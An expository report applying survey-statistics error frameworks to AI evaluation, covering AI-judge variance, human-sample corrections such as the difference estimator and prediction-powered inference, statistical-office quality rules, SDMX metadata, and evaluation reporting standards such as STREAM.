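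Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, points out that people almost never care about the particular items on a test. They report the score because they expect it to generalize. The Royal Statistical Society's *AI is Statistics* (2026) argues that benchmarks are often narrow and don't reflect the tasks people use AI for. A high score on short programming tasks may reveal little about whether a model can maintain a bank's payment software. A certificate that says "solved 80% of these 500 tasks" is easy to defend. One that says "solves 80% of tasks of this kind" needs a wider interval and an account of how the benchmark's makers chose the tasks, and one that says "can do a programmer's job" needs different evidence.

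### Five sources of survey error

Once a statistical office has defined what it is measuring, it can ask how an estimate might differ from the true value. Total survey error is the sum of all the errors in a survey figure, from design to processing. The Office of Management and Budget's *Measuring and Reporting Sources of Error in Surveys* (2001), written by a committee of US government statisticians, sorts these errors into five sources.

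Coverage error arises when the list from which an office draws its sample leaves some people out or includes others twice. Sampling error arises by chance, because the office interviews only some of the people on the list. Nonresponse error arises when the people who don't answer differ from those who do. This is a growing worry in the UK, where fewer households now take part. Measurement error is the difference between the answer an office records and the truth. It can occur because a question was confusing or the respondent misremembered. Processing error arises afterwards, when staff type in answers, sort them into categories, correct apparent mistakes and fill in gaps.

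The standard errors BLS publishes with its unemployment estimates cover only sampling error. In *calculating standard errors and confidence intervals*, BLS acknowledges that it doesn't know the full extent of the other errors in its household survey, though it considers their effect on unemployment rates small. *Total survey error*, a standard account, explains that estimating each component of error requires burdensome survey designs that most surveys don't use. The Office of Management and Budget's committee found that 78% of the federal reports it reviewed mentioned processing as a source of error. Only 4% gave an error rate for coding, which is the sorting of answers into categories, and none gave one for typing mistakes. Statistics Sweden has been more systematic. According to *Chinks in the armor*, its scoring system divides accuracy into sampling error and seven other types of error.

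A statistical office can sometimes estimate the total error without measuring each source. Once a year BLS compares its survey estimate of the number of US jobs in March with a nearly complete count from unemployment insurance records. BLS calls the gap a benchmark revision (unrelated to AI benchmarks) and treats it as a rough proxy for total survey error. Over the ten years to early 2026, the gap averaged 0.2% of all jobs, ignoring its direction. The comparison is only as accurate as the records, and it can't show which of the five sources of error caused the gap.

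### Why a larger sample does not cure bias

Some errors cancel out over many repetitions and others don't. Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework* explains the difference by imagining that a researcher runs the same survey 1,000 times. Bias is the gap between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the true value. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. Statisticians combine the two in the mean squared error, the average of the squared distances between the estimates and the truth:

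mean squared error = bias² + variance

The formula works because each estimate's error is the sum of a fixed part, the bias, and a random part that averages to zero. When we square the errors and average them, the products of the two parts also average to zero.

Suppose the true share of people who support a policy is 50%, but supporters are more likely to respond, so the survey overstates support by 3 points on average. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is 1.6 points and the typical total error, the square root of 3² + 1.6², is 3.4 points. With 100,000 respondents, the standard error falls to 0.16 points, but the typical total error is still 3.0 points. The larger survey is slightly more accurate but much more misleading, because its 95% confidence interval almost never contains the true value, while the smaller survey's does a little over half the time.

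Two large US surveys made this mistake when they measured vaccination in 2021. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared them with official counts of first doses. By May, a survey that recruited through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week was 17 points too high. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse Survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, was 14 points too high. The official counts had errors too, but Bradley's summary, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), puts the Facebook survey's error at 14 to 20 points even if those counts were off by 5%. The usual formula gives a standard error of 0.1 points for 250,000 responses and about 17 points for a random sample of nine people. A survey of about 1,000 people that followed good practice was much more accurate than either large survey.

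A formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, set out in *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026), shows how a small imbalance in who responds can cause a large error. It multiplies the usual standard error by the correlation between whether people respond and what they would answer, and by the square root of the number of people who did not respond. Suppose 250,000 out of 250 million adults respond and the correlation is 0.01, which most researchers would call negligible. The square root is about 15,800, so the true error is 158 times the usual standard error, or about 16 points. When an office picks people at random and they all answer, the correlation is so close to zero that the error is no longer inflated.

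Most surveys are somewhere in between. In US election polls from 1998 to 2014, the typical error was about twice what the pollsters' figures implied, according to the same post. The right multiplier depends on how the pollster found its respondents, so doubling every margin of error would be a poor rule. Analysts also can't always separate bias from variance neatly. The Office of Management and Budget's committee gives the example of interviewers, who can push all answers in one direction and also differ from one another.

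### The same errors in an AI evaluation

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) adapts total survey error to AI evaluations and calls the result total evaluation error. He concentrates on variance, but all five sources of survey error have counterparts in AI evaluations.

| Survey error | Counterpart in an AI evaluation | Example |
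|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The choice of items leaves out some kinds of task | A test of toxic language contains no coded hate speech |
| Sampling | The items happen to be easier or harder than usual | Another 500 tasks would give a different score |
| Nonresponse | Refusals, crashes and time-outs leave nothing to score | The evaluator drops the prompts that a model refused |
| Measurement | Prompt wording, judge choice or earlier exposure to the items affects the score | A stricter AI judge passes fewer replies |
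| Processing | Scoring bugs turn right answers into wrong ones | A program expects "B" and rejects "(B)" |

Nonresponse is easy to overlook because an evaluator can remove it with one line of code. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 risky prompts and gives safe replies to 63 of the other 70. Its safety score is 90% if the evaluator drops the refusals, 93% if the evaluator counts them as safe, and 63% if the evaluator counts only replies that are both safe and helpful. These scores measure different things, so the evaluator should choose one before seeing the results.

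Models may have seen test items in training, a source of error with no close equivalent in surveys. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) argues that benchmark scores mix large-scale memorisation with real generalization. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 100 of 500 tasks and can solve 75% of the rest. It solves 100 plus 300, or 80%. This is its correct accuracy on the benchmark, but it is 5 points higher than its accuracy on tasks it hasn't memorised. Adding more tasks won't reduce this bias if the model has memorised the same proportion of them. The paper proposes a test that developers haven't seen, with some questions reworded to detect models that depend on familiar phrasing.

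A scoring bug can be mistaken for a property of the model. Messing tried five wordings of the instructions for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One wording didn't ask for a letter as the answer, so many responses ran too long and were cut off. After he excluded that wording, differences among the remaining wordings explained only 2.7% of the variance in the average score. If he had kept it and marked the cut-off answers as wrong, the figure would have been 70%, and a reader might have concluded that the models were extremely sensitive to phrasing.

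### Why more items cannot fix one judge

Messing's main argument concerns AI judges. An evaluator who has 2,000 replies scored by one judge usually calculates a standard error from the 2,000 scores alone. But another reasonable judge might have been stricter on all of them. A simplified version of his formula, which leaves out prompt wording and repeated runs, has three terms:

variance of the average score = item variance / N + judge variance / M + interaction variance / (N × M)

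Here N is the number of items and M is the number of judges. Item variance measures how much scores differ between items, and judge variance measures how much judges differ in overall strictness. Interaction variance measures how much judges disagree about particular items, such as when one objects to medical replies and another to legal ones. The judge term is divided by M but not by N, so adding items does not reduce it.

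A hypothetical test has an item spread (the square root of the item variance) of 0.3, a judge spread of 0.05 and no interaction. Pass-or-fail scores have an item spread of 0.3 when 90% of replies pass. With a judge spread of 0.05, changing the judge typically moves the pass rate by several percentage points.

| Items | Judges | Ordinary standard error | Standard error with judge choice included |
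|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.030 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.030 | 0.039 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.003 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.003 | 0.025 |

With one judge and 10,000 items, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 0.003, but the real standard error is about 0.05. Using four judges halves the real error to about 0.025. Four judges scoring 100 items each, or 400 judgements in total, give a more precise result than one judge scoring 10,000.

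Whether the judge's strictness counts as error depends on what is being measured. If the certified claim is that a named version of a named judge passed 90% of the replies, the choice of judge is part of the definition and the ordinary standard error is fair. If the claim is that 90% of the replies are safe, readers will assume that another competent judge would have agreed, so the certificate needs the wider interval.

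In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. His safety test used 36 prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark run by the industry body MLCommons. Four models answered the prompts, and three AI judges scored the 141 answers that remained after he dropped three refusals. The judge panel accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between judges about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%. Most answers were plainly safe, and the judges disagreed mainly about the 6% or so that were borderline.

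He then projected what other designs would achieve. Using three prompt wordings and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Using fewer items and more judges could cut the error by 9% without raising the original cost.

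These percentages won't carry over to every test. Three judges are too few to give a reliable estimate of how much judges in general differ, although the judge-related share of the variance stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out each judge in turn. On MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, so adding questions was the more effective way to reduce error. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find where the variance comes from before spending money on the full test.

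He also showed that collecting more data can make an interval less trustworthy. He had AI judges replace the human voters in 4,676 Chatbot Arena contests and calculated 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt wording. The intervals were meant to contain the average over all the judges and wordings he used. They performed reasonably well with 100 contests per model, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around one judge's opinion. Since the average also came from AI judges, the result concerns consistency across judges and wordings, not whether the judges picked the right winners.

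Averaging reduces how much developers gain by submitting many variants and publishing the best. On the same contests, a developer that submitted 27 equally good variants could expect to gain 56 rating points from luck and from exploiting a single judge's quirks. Averaging over three judges and five wordings reduced the expected gain to 32 points.

A similar difficulty affects tests of AI agents, which run inside a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Terminal-Bench 2.0 ranks models on 89 computing tasks. Its published intervals reflect repeated runs of the same tasks in one harness, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing allowed for the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two models are equally good, and BLS tells its users to run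 a formal test in such cases. The published intervals are appropriate for anyone who only wants to know how the models did on those 89 tasks in that harness, but they don't support a claim that one model is generally the better agent.

Messing has a stake in the subject because MLCommons paid his salary for this work and he has accepted a job at Google DeepMind. But he publishes the formula and the designs, and the central point follows from arithmetic anyone can check.

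### When all the judges are wrong together

Total evaluation error measures how much the judges disagree, not whether they are right, so it misses mistakes they all share. Suppose all four judges in the invented example pass 5 percentage points too many replies because none of them recognises a particular drug interaction. The standard error is still 0.025, but the typical error including this shared mistake is the square root of 0.05² + 0.025², or about 0.056. Recruiting 40 similar judges would reduce it only to about 0.05.

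There is some evidence that averaging also makes judges more accurate. On Chatbot Arena, using several judges and wordings raised agreement with human voters from 67.0% to 72.5% when judges scored each reply from 1 to 5, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the two replies directly. Averaging removes individual quirks but not errors that every judge makes.

After a census, a statistical office often interviews a sample of households to find out whom it missed, but this check can also be biased. Tam and Holmberg (2026), in *A Total Statistical Error Framework for Comparing Census Data Collection Methods*, simulated such a check using Australian census records from 2021. When people who had avoided the census also tended to avoid the check, some of the error estimates for particular groups were severely biased. The office knew who had failed to answer the census, and allowing for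 this in its calculations removed about 90% of the bias.

An evaluator who uses one AI judge to check another runs a similar risk, especially if both models were trained on much the same text. Unlike the census office, the evaluator usually has no record of which errors the judges share, and needs a sample of human-checked replies to identify them.

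## Checking machine-made scores against a human-checked sample

When people check a sample of an AI judge's verdicts, the average error in the sample shows how far off the judge's overall rate is likely to be, so an evaluator can correct for it. Survey statisticians have had a formula for this correction since the 1970s, but AI evaluators have been slower to use one. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines either treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rules of thumb to them.

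### Machine learning inside statistical offices

Statistical offices face the same problem when they use machine learning to code occupations. People describe their jobs in their own words, such as "I drive a bus", and the office has to give each answer a code from a standard list before it can count the people in each occupation. A model trained on past answers can assign many of these codes.

*Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2022), a handbook from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), describes how several offices divide the work of assigning codes between models and people. Statistics Canada and BLS let a model assign a code only when its confidence is above a threshold, and people code the rest. At BLS, a neural network assigns more than 85% of the codes in a survey of workplace injuries. Statistics Norway more cautiously has its model suggest the five most likely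 industry codes for a new company, and a person chooses one or rejects them all.

A threshold sends doubtful cases to people, but nobody looks at the cases where the model is confident and wrong. Offices therefore also need to compare the model's codes with a "golden data set", cases that staff have coded by hand carefully enough to treat as correct. BLS found that its network was more accurate than its ordinary human coders on all six codes it assigns. If BLS had treated those coders' answers as correct, it would have marked the network wrong whenever the network was right and the coders were wrong.

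Statistical offices can tolerate individual errors if the totals are right. Dumpert (2025), in *On the Interplay of Legal Requirements, Quality Aspects and Ethical Risks*, makes this point about the German statistical office, where he works. If a model codes 100 nurses as care workers and 100 care workers as nurses, both counts are still correct. Errors seldom cancel exactly, so the office has to estimate the error left in the counts.

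### The difference estimator

The statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published a solution in 1976, the difference estimator:

corrected average = average machine score over all cases + average of (human score − machine score) over the checked cases

The first term is precise but may be biased, and the second estimates the bias. If the machine's average is 12% and the true average is 15%, the human scores average 3 points higher than the machine's across all cases. The gap in a random sample also averages 3 points over repeated samples, so the sum of the two terms averages 15%, however poor the machine is.

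Suppose an AI judge flags 1,200 of 10,000 outputs as unsafe, or 12%. People then check 500 outputs chosen at random. They flag 25 that the judge missed and clear 10 that it flagged. Each miss counts as +1, each false alarm as −1 and each agreement as 0, so the average difference is (25 − 10) / 500, or 3 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's 12% gives a corrected rate of 15%.

The margin of error depends on how much these differences vary. The average of their squares is 35/500, or 0.07. Subtracting the square of their average, 0.03², leaves a variance of 0.0691. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 1.2 points and a 95% margin of error of about 2.3 points.

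| Method | Estimated unsafe rate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge alone, 10,000 outputs | 12% | 0.6 points |
| People alone, 500 outputs | 15% | 3.1 points |
| AI judge corrected by people | 15% | 2.3 points |

The judge alone gives the narrowest margin and the worst estimate. The second row assumes that the judge flagged 60 of the 500 sampled outputs, in line with its overall rate, so people flagged 60 − 10 + 25 = 75.

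The corrected estimate is more precise than the human sample alone because it adjusts for a sample that happens to contain too many or too few outputs that the judge flagged. If the sample had contained 70 such outputs, with the same 25 misses and 10 false alarms, people would have flagged 85 and the human sample alone would have given 17%. The corrected estimate would still have been 15%, because it uses the judge's rate over all 10,000 outputs. Without a judge, an evaluator would need about 920 human labels to get the same 2.3-point margin.

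### Prediction-powered inference

Machine learning researchers call this method prediction-powered inference (PPI). Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that the PPI and difference estimator formulas are identical for an average. Mozer thinks machine learning researchers haven't fully acknowledged this, although the original paper, *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), states that its estimator for an average is the difference estimator.

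Survey statisticians call the approach model-assisted. The model makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate is valid even if the model is wrong, because the sample is random. The newer research extends the method to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) gives a version for surveys that weight some respondents more than others. An evaluator could use it when some kinds of prompt are rarer in the test than in real use.

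Survey statisticians usually want the rate for the 10,000 outputs in hand, which is the equivalent of benchmark accuracy. They can narrow the margin to 2.2 points because people have already checked a twentieth of those outputs. Machine learning researchers usually want the equivalent of generalized accuracy, and estimating that widens the margin to about 2.4 points.

### When the judge is too weak to help

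*Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) explains that the difference estimator is unbiased whatever the quality of the predictions. But poor predictions don't improve its precision and can even reduce it. Suppose a second judge also flags 12% of the outputs, but people checking the sample of 500 find 60 misses and 45 false alarms. The corrected rate is again 15%, but the margin is 4.0 points, which is wider than the margin from the human sample alone. Both judges flag the same share of outputs, so the human sample is needed to tell which one is useful.

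A tuned version avoids this loss by multiplying the judge's contribution by a factor estimated from the sample, which is smaller for a weak judge. Survey statisticians call this the generalised regression estimator, and machine learning researchers call it PPI++. For the first judge, the factor is about 0.78 and the margin falls slightly, to 2.2 points. For the second, the factor is about 0.11 and the margin is 3.1 points, the same as with human checks alone.

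Another correction, familiar from medical testing, starts from the judge's error rates. In the example, the first judge caught 50 of the 75 unsafe outputs in the sample (its sensitivity, 66.7%) and passed 415 of the 425 safe ones (its specificity, 97.6%). The true rate is then:

(judge's rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This also gives 15%. But when a judge is barely better than guessing, the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in the estimated rates produce large errors in the result.

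In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena. They used three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 contests per pair, and two AI judges. In each trial they used the human votes from a random tenth of the contests to correct the judge, and calculated a 90% interval for how often people preferred the first model. Over 1,000 trials, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true rate in three of the six combinations of judge and model pair. Tuned intervals contained it close to 90% of the time in all six.

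The tuned intervals were also 27 to 30 percentage points wide, and those based on error rates were 76 to 96 points wide, which is close to useless. The usual formula would give an interval about 25 points wide from 45 human votes alone. The correction made the results trustworthy, but using judges this weak seems to have saved no human labour.

### What the human sample must be like

The sample has to be random. Checking only the outputs that the judge flagged, which may look the most interesting, would leave the judge's misses uncounted. In the example, people would clear a sixth of the flagged outputs, and the estimated rate would fall from the judge's 12% to 10%, further from the truth.

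A random sample can give some outputs a higher chance of selection than others, as long as the evaluator knows the chances and weights the results accordingly. Mozer recommends a rule from 1934, Neyman allocation, which assigns more checks to groups where the machine's errors vary more. For the first judge, the rule would assign about 90 of the 500 checks to the flagged outputs instead of 60. That would narrow the margin only to 2.2 points. The gain could be larger if the judge also gave confidence scores that separated easy cases from hard ones.

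The human labels also have to be better than the judge's, because the formula moves the estimate towards what the labellers would have said. If they miss one unsafe output in five and raise no false alarms, a corrected rate of 15% means the true rate is nearly 19%, and the margin of error doesn't account for the difference. If a model outperforms ordinary coders, as BLS's did, correcting its results with those coders' labels could make the total less accurate. The checkers need to be experts, or at least to have more time and information than the people who normally do the job.

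A correction can go out of date when the system changes. Suppose a new version produces unsafe outputs 30% of the time, and the first judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge will flag about 21.6% of the outputs, and adding the old 3-point correction gives only 24.6%. The method based on error rates would still give 30%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind and lists this robustness among its advantages. But if the new version's unsafe outputs are also harder to recognise, the judge's sensitivity will fall and both corrections will give wrong estimates.

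Error rates can vary greatly with the material. When US Census Bureau researchers tested a language model on occupation coding, it agreed with expert codes for 81% of descriptions from a survey but only 42% from tax forms, which were less detailed. An evaluator should therefore draw a new sample whenever the system under test changes.

The same applies when the judge changes. Mozer warns that companies often update language models without notice. If one version scored the outputs that people checked and a later version scored the rest, the sample doesn't measure the later version's errors.

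The Office for National Statistics faces this difficulty with *Survey Assist*, a tool that uses a Google language model to ask people follow-up questions about their work and then code their answers. The tool is still in development, according to its public record. Staff are testing it against thousands of responses that clerks have coded, but the office doesn't expect clerks to review the codes once the tool is in use. It plans to run the tool regularly on a fixed set of expert-coded answers, including when Google updates the model.

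A fixed set works well for detecting when the tool gets worse, because the answers stay the same and any drop in accuracy must come from the tool. But it can't show how well the tool codes this quarter's answers, which may describe jobs that were rare when staff built the set. Checking a few hundred fresh answers each quarter would add little work to a survey that asks about 90,000 households a year to take part, and would also let the office correct its totals.

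### Comparing two systems

Applying the same correction to every system can make comparisons misleading. Suppose systems A and B both produce unsafe outputs 15% of the time, but the judge flags 10% of A's outputs and 14% of B's, perhaps because A's bad replies are more polished. If people check equal numbers from each and the evaluator pools the results, the average correction is 3 points. The corrected rates are 13% and 17%, so A still looks safer. As Mozer shows, labelling more outputs doesn't reduce this bias. The evaluator has to correct each system separately, adding 5 points for A and 1 for B, which requires a large enough human-checked sample from each.

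Statistical offices have the same concern about groups of people. Dumpert describes a fair method as one that doesn't systematically over- or underestimate the figures for particular subgroups. For example, a national count of nurses can be correct even though the count is too low in one region and too high in another. *Connecting algorithmic fairness to quality dimensions in machine learning in official statistics* (Schenk and Kern, 2024) also relates fairness to statistical quality.

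### When the labellers disagree

The difference estimator treats the human label as the truth, but people often disagree about the right label. The UNECE handbook notes that even experienced coders can give the same description different codes. *EuroExec* (2026), which used human experts to evaluate AI on executives' decisions, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different numbers. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists this lack of reproducibility among the reasons for using AI judges. An AI judge may be more consistent than human evaluators, but it can still repeat the same errors.

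Slips that cancel out only widen the margin of error, but a difference in strictness between doctors changes the estimate itself. If one doctor flags 75 of the 500 sampled outputs and another flags 90, the corrected rate is 15% with the first doctor's labels and 18% with the second's. The formula gives no way to tell which doctor is right, and, as with the choice of AI judge, checking more outputs won't remove the difference.

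The evaluator has to decide beforehand how to combine the labels. Suppose three doctors check 100 replies for safety, and 30 of the replies draw an objection from exactly one doctor while the rest draw none. The share of unsafe replies is 0% by majority vote, 10% if the evaluator averages the three doctors' individual rates, and 30% if one objection is enough to count a reply as unsafe. A certificate should state which rule the evaluator used. Having several people independently label at least part of the sample would also show readers how much the result depends on who did the labelling.

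### Whether existing quality rules are enough

A sample can correct one set of results, but an office also has to decide whether to rely on a model month after month. The UNECE handbook contains a Quality Framework for Statistical Algorithms for this purpose. Its five dimensions apply to traditional methods as well as machine learning.

| Dimension | What the framework asks | A matching question about an AI judge |
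|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are the results close to the truth, including on new data? | How often do experts overrule it on outputs that nobody used to tune it? |
| Explainability | Can people understand how the inputs affect the result? | Does it respond to the danger in a reply or to the reply's length? |
| Reproducibility | Do the same data and method give the same result, and do reasonable alternatives support it? | Does it repeat its verdicts, and do other judges broadly agree? |
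| Timeliness | How long do development and processing take? | How soon can people check it again after an update? |
| Cost effectiveness | How much accuracy does the office get for its money? | Does it save more human labour than it takes to check? |

Explainability still matters after a random sample has measured the errors. The framework gives the example of a system for predicting patients' risk of pneumonia from X-rays, which turned out to have learned which type of X-ray machine the doctors had used. The machine type was a good clue because doctors usually used portable machines for patients in critical condition. A sample from the same hospital might have shown few errors, but the system would have failed as soon as the doctors changed how they chose machines.

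Official statisticians disagree about how much they need to add to their existing rules to govern machine learning. In his paper for Statistics Canada's 2024 symposium, Dumpert considers six ethical risks of machine learning: incorrect statistics, profiling of individuals, shifting responsibility to an algorithm, leaks of sensitive data, amplified bias and environmental damage. He concludes that German law and existing quality rules already deal with all of these except environmental damage. For example, German law forbids statistical offices to combine data in ways that allow profiling, and holds them responsible for what their algorithms do. He therefore sees no need for a separate ethical framework.

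Others identify five areas where quality frameworks need development: documenting the data used to train a model, explaining where algorithms enter the production of a figure, validating the results over time, describing the uncertainty that the algorithm adds, and keeping records of each version so that offices can reproduce old figures. UNECE's *Responsible AI for Official Statistics Framework* offers separate guidance on fairness, accountability, transparency and validity, with examples.

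These positions are closer than they seem. The rules Dumpert defends include some written for machine learning, since Germany has already made six quality dimensions for it binding, adding robustness to a list much like UNECE's. He also leaves out generative AI for tasks such as summarising and translating text. Supporters of the five additions want to put them in existing quality reports instead of creating new ones. Dumpert asks whether the rules cover the risks, while the supporters ask whether an office has the information and procedures to follow the rules.

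Dumpert's case is strongest when an office trains its own model on answers its staff have coded, and weaker when the office rents a language model from a company. The law can make the office responsible for the results, but the office may not know what data the company used for training, and it can't rerun last year's model if the company has withdrawn it.

AI evaluators who use a commercial judge also don't know how it works, but they can measure its errors on a random human-checked sample. To let others check the result later, they need to keep the outputs, the judge's verdicts, the human labels and the exact version of the judge.

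## Writing the record that travels with the figure

Few readers will look at an evaluator's stored outputs and labels. Most see the score somewhere else, such as in a comparison table, a news story or a chatbot's reply, and need information beside it to understand it. Statisticians call this information metadata.

Structural metadata identify what a figure measures, the place, time and unit it refers to, and whether it is final. Reference metadata describe its content and quality, as Interoperable Europe's *Reference metadata reporting standards* explains. Anyone quoting the November fall of 6,000 in US payroll jobs needs structural metadata to attach it to the right month, and reference metadata to know that the survey can't distinguish such a small fall from no change.

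### How SDMX encodes one observation

Statistical agencies exchange figures through SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange), a standard that lets one agency's computers read another's data. In SDMX, each published value is an observation. Its dimensions are the labels that together identify it, and its attributes are further facts about it. Code lists fix the permitted entries, so agencies that share a list all write "monthly" as M. A simplified record of the payroll figure could look like this:

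| Component | Role | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Dimension | M | Monthly |
| Area | Dimension | US | United States |
| Indicator | Dimension | PAYROLL_CHANGE | Change in payroll jobs since the previous month |
| Adjustment | Dimension | S | Seasonally adjusted |
| Period | Dimension | 2026-11 | November 2026 |
| Value | Observation | −6 | |
| Unit | Attribute | JOBS | Number of jobs |
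| Multiplier | Attribute | 3 | Thousands (10³) |
| Status | Attribute | P | Provisional |

Changing the period to 2026-10 would identify a different observation. The attributes don't identify the observation, but a reader who ignored the multiplier would think the US had lost six jobs.

SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025) reserves P for a value an agency produced by its standard method but almost certainly expects to revise. Other codes mark a break in the series (B), an estimate made from limited data (E), low reliability (U) and a value the agency has suppressed, for instance to protect confidentiality (Q). If an agency gives no status, users can assume A, a normal value. This default is convenient but risky, because an unreliable figure looks normal if someone forgets to flag it. In November 2025 the list gained a separate code for "status unknown", which agencies can use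 instead of leaving the field blank.

The code P means that users should expect a revision. They also need to know how large revisions usually are, and that information belongs in a quality report.

### What goes into a European quality report

European offices write these reports under the Single Integrated Metadata Structure (SIMS), which has 19 main headings and 80 sub-headings. A 2023 European Commission recommendation invites member states to use it (Morente-Oria, 2025, *SIMS*). The guidance is in Eurostat's *European Statistical System (ESS) handbook for quality and metadata reports* (2020).

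The first headings cover whom to contact, when the office last updated the report, what the figures describe, their units and the period they refer to. The next headings cover the office's legal mandate, confidentiality, release policy, frequency of publication and accessibility. The quality headings are quality management, relevance, accuracy, timeliness, and coherence and comparability. The rest cover cost and burden, revisions, statistical processing and any other comments.

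Two related standards cover production in more detail. The Data Documentation Initiative (DDI) is a standard for documenting surveys, down to the wording of each question and the codes for its answers. The Generic Statistical Business Process Model (GSBPM) divides production into eight phases, from specifying needs to evaluating the results, so that offices can describe their work in the same terms.

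Under accuracy, a producer must name the main sources of random and systematic error and assess their combined effect on the most important estimates. If the producer can't measure a bias, it should still give its best judgement of the direction and rough size, and explain what it is doing to reduce the bias. For sample surveys, the producer also reports sampling errors and nonresponse rates.

Some offices are frank about what they don't know. Spain's report on industrial producer prices for 2017, which Eurostat reprints, says that leaving small firms out of the sample biases the estimate and that the office has no information about how much. Statistics Sweden says it can't calculate one overall measure of error for GDP, because GDP draws on too many sources and assumptions. It instead publishes the gap between its estimates of total supply and total use, which should be equal. For 2011 the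 gap was 2.1% of GDP in current prices before staff analysed it, and 0.1% before the final automatic adjustment. The larger figure is a better guide to the quality of the sources, because the smaller one partly reflects the staff's work to make the two estimates agree.

Under "Revision", the producer gives the schedule of planned revisions, the reasons for them and their average size, preferably over at least three years. If a mistake forced an unplanned revision, the producer must describe the mistake and what it has done to avoid another one.

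Under comparability over time, the producer states whether the series has had no changes, minor changes, or a break. After a break, the most helpful response is to recalculate the old figures by the new method or to run both series side by side for a while. An office with less money can publish a conversion factor, which helps users more than only describing the change.

Producers must also point out where their definitions differ from international ones. For a few statistics, two countries measure the same thing and can check each other's figures. If Belgium counts 10% more people leaving for the Netherlands than the Dutch count arriving, either someone has miscounted or the two offices define migrants differently.

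### What the AI reporting formats require

Evaluators' scores for the same AI model can differ by much more than 10%. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of LLaMA 65B, a language model with published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The evaluators had used different software to run the test.

Every Eval Ever is a format and a public database for AI evaluation results. Each record has sections for who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores with their errors. Contributors can attach the individual questions and answers. Very few fields are compulsory, so the database can include old results whose details are lost. Records show when a setting is missing, which is safer than treating an unmarked value as normal, as SDMX does. Nobody can alter a record once the project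 has accepted it, so contributors fix errors through separate corrections and retractions. Both LLaMA scores are in the database.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is more demanding but narrower, since it was designed for benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover the relevance of the test, how evaluators built and graded it, how they prompted the model, the results, the comparison with human experts, and the interpretation. For example, developers should state the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the number of runs, and what evidence would have changed their conclusion. STREAM assesses the reporting and not the test, so a full account of a poor test would still score well.

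Florian Bordes and colleagues' *Eval Factsheets* (2025) is a questionnaire about an evaluation's context, scope, structure, method and alignment. It documents how a test works rather than what happened when someone ran it on a particular model. Bordes and colleagues tried it on ImageNet (image recognition), HumanEval (programming) and MT-Bench (conversations scored by an AI judge).

NIST AI 800-2 is guidance rather than a form. NIST invited comments on a draft until 31 March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the practices are voluntary, so developers don't have to report anything under them. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI institutes, refers readers to AI 800-2 for more on testing AI agents. NAAIMES doesn't cover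 how to interpret results, although non-specialists need the most help with this.

### How much developers report

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three of the most detailed model reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

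Each report contained useful details that the others left out. A report that combined the best practice from all three would have met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly. None of the three gave a sample question, a full account of how the developer prompted the model, or concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion.

An omission can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one answer. The test's makers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have stopped distinguishing between good models, so a reader of the OpenAI report could have missed a real increase in a dangerous skill.

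All three assessors had helped to write STREAM, though they invited the companies to challenge their judgements. The reports came out before STREAM did, so the developers weren't breaking any rule. The assessors' impression was that reporting had become more detailed over time, and the 2025 scores may not describe the reports that developers publish now.

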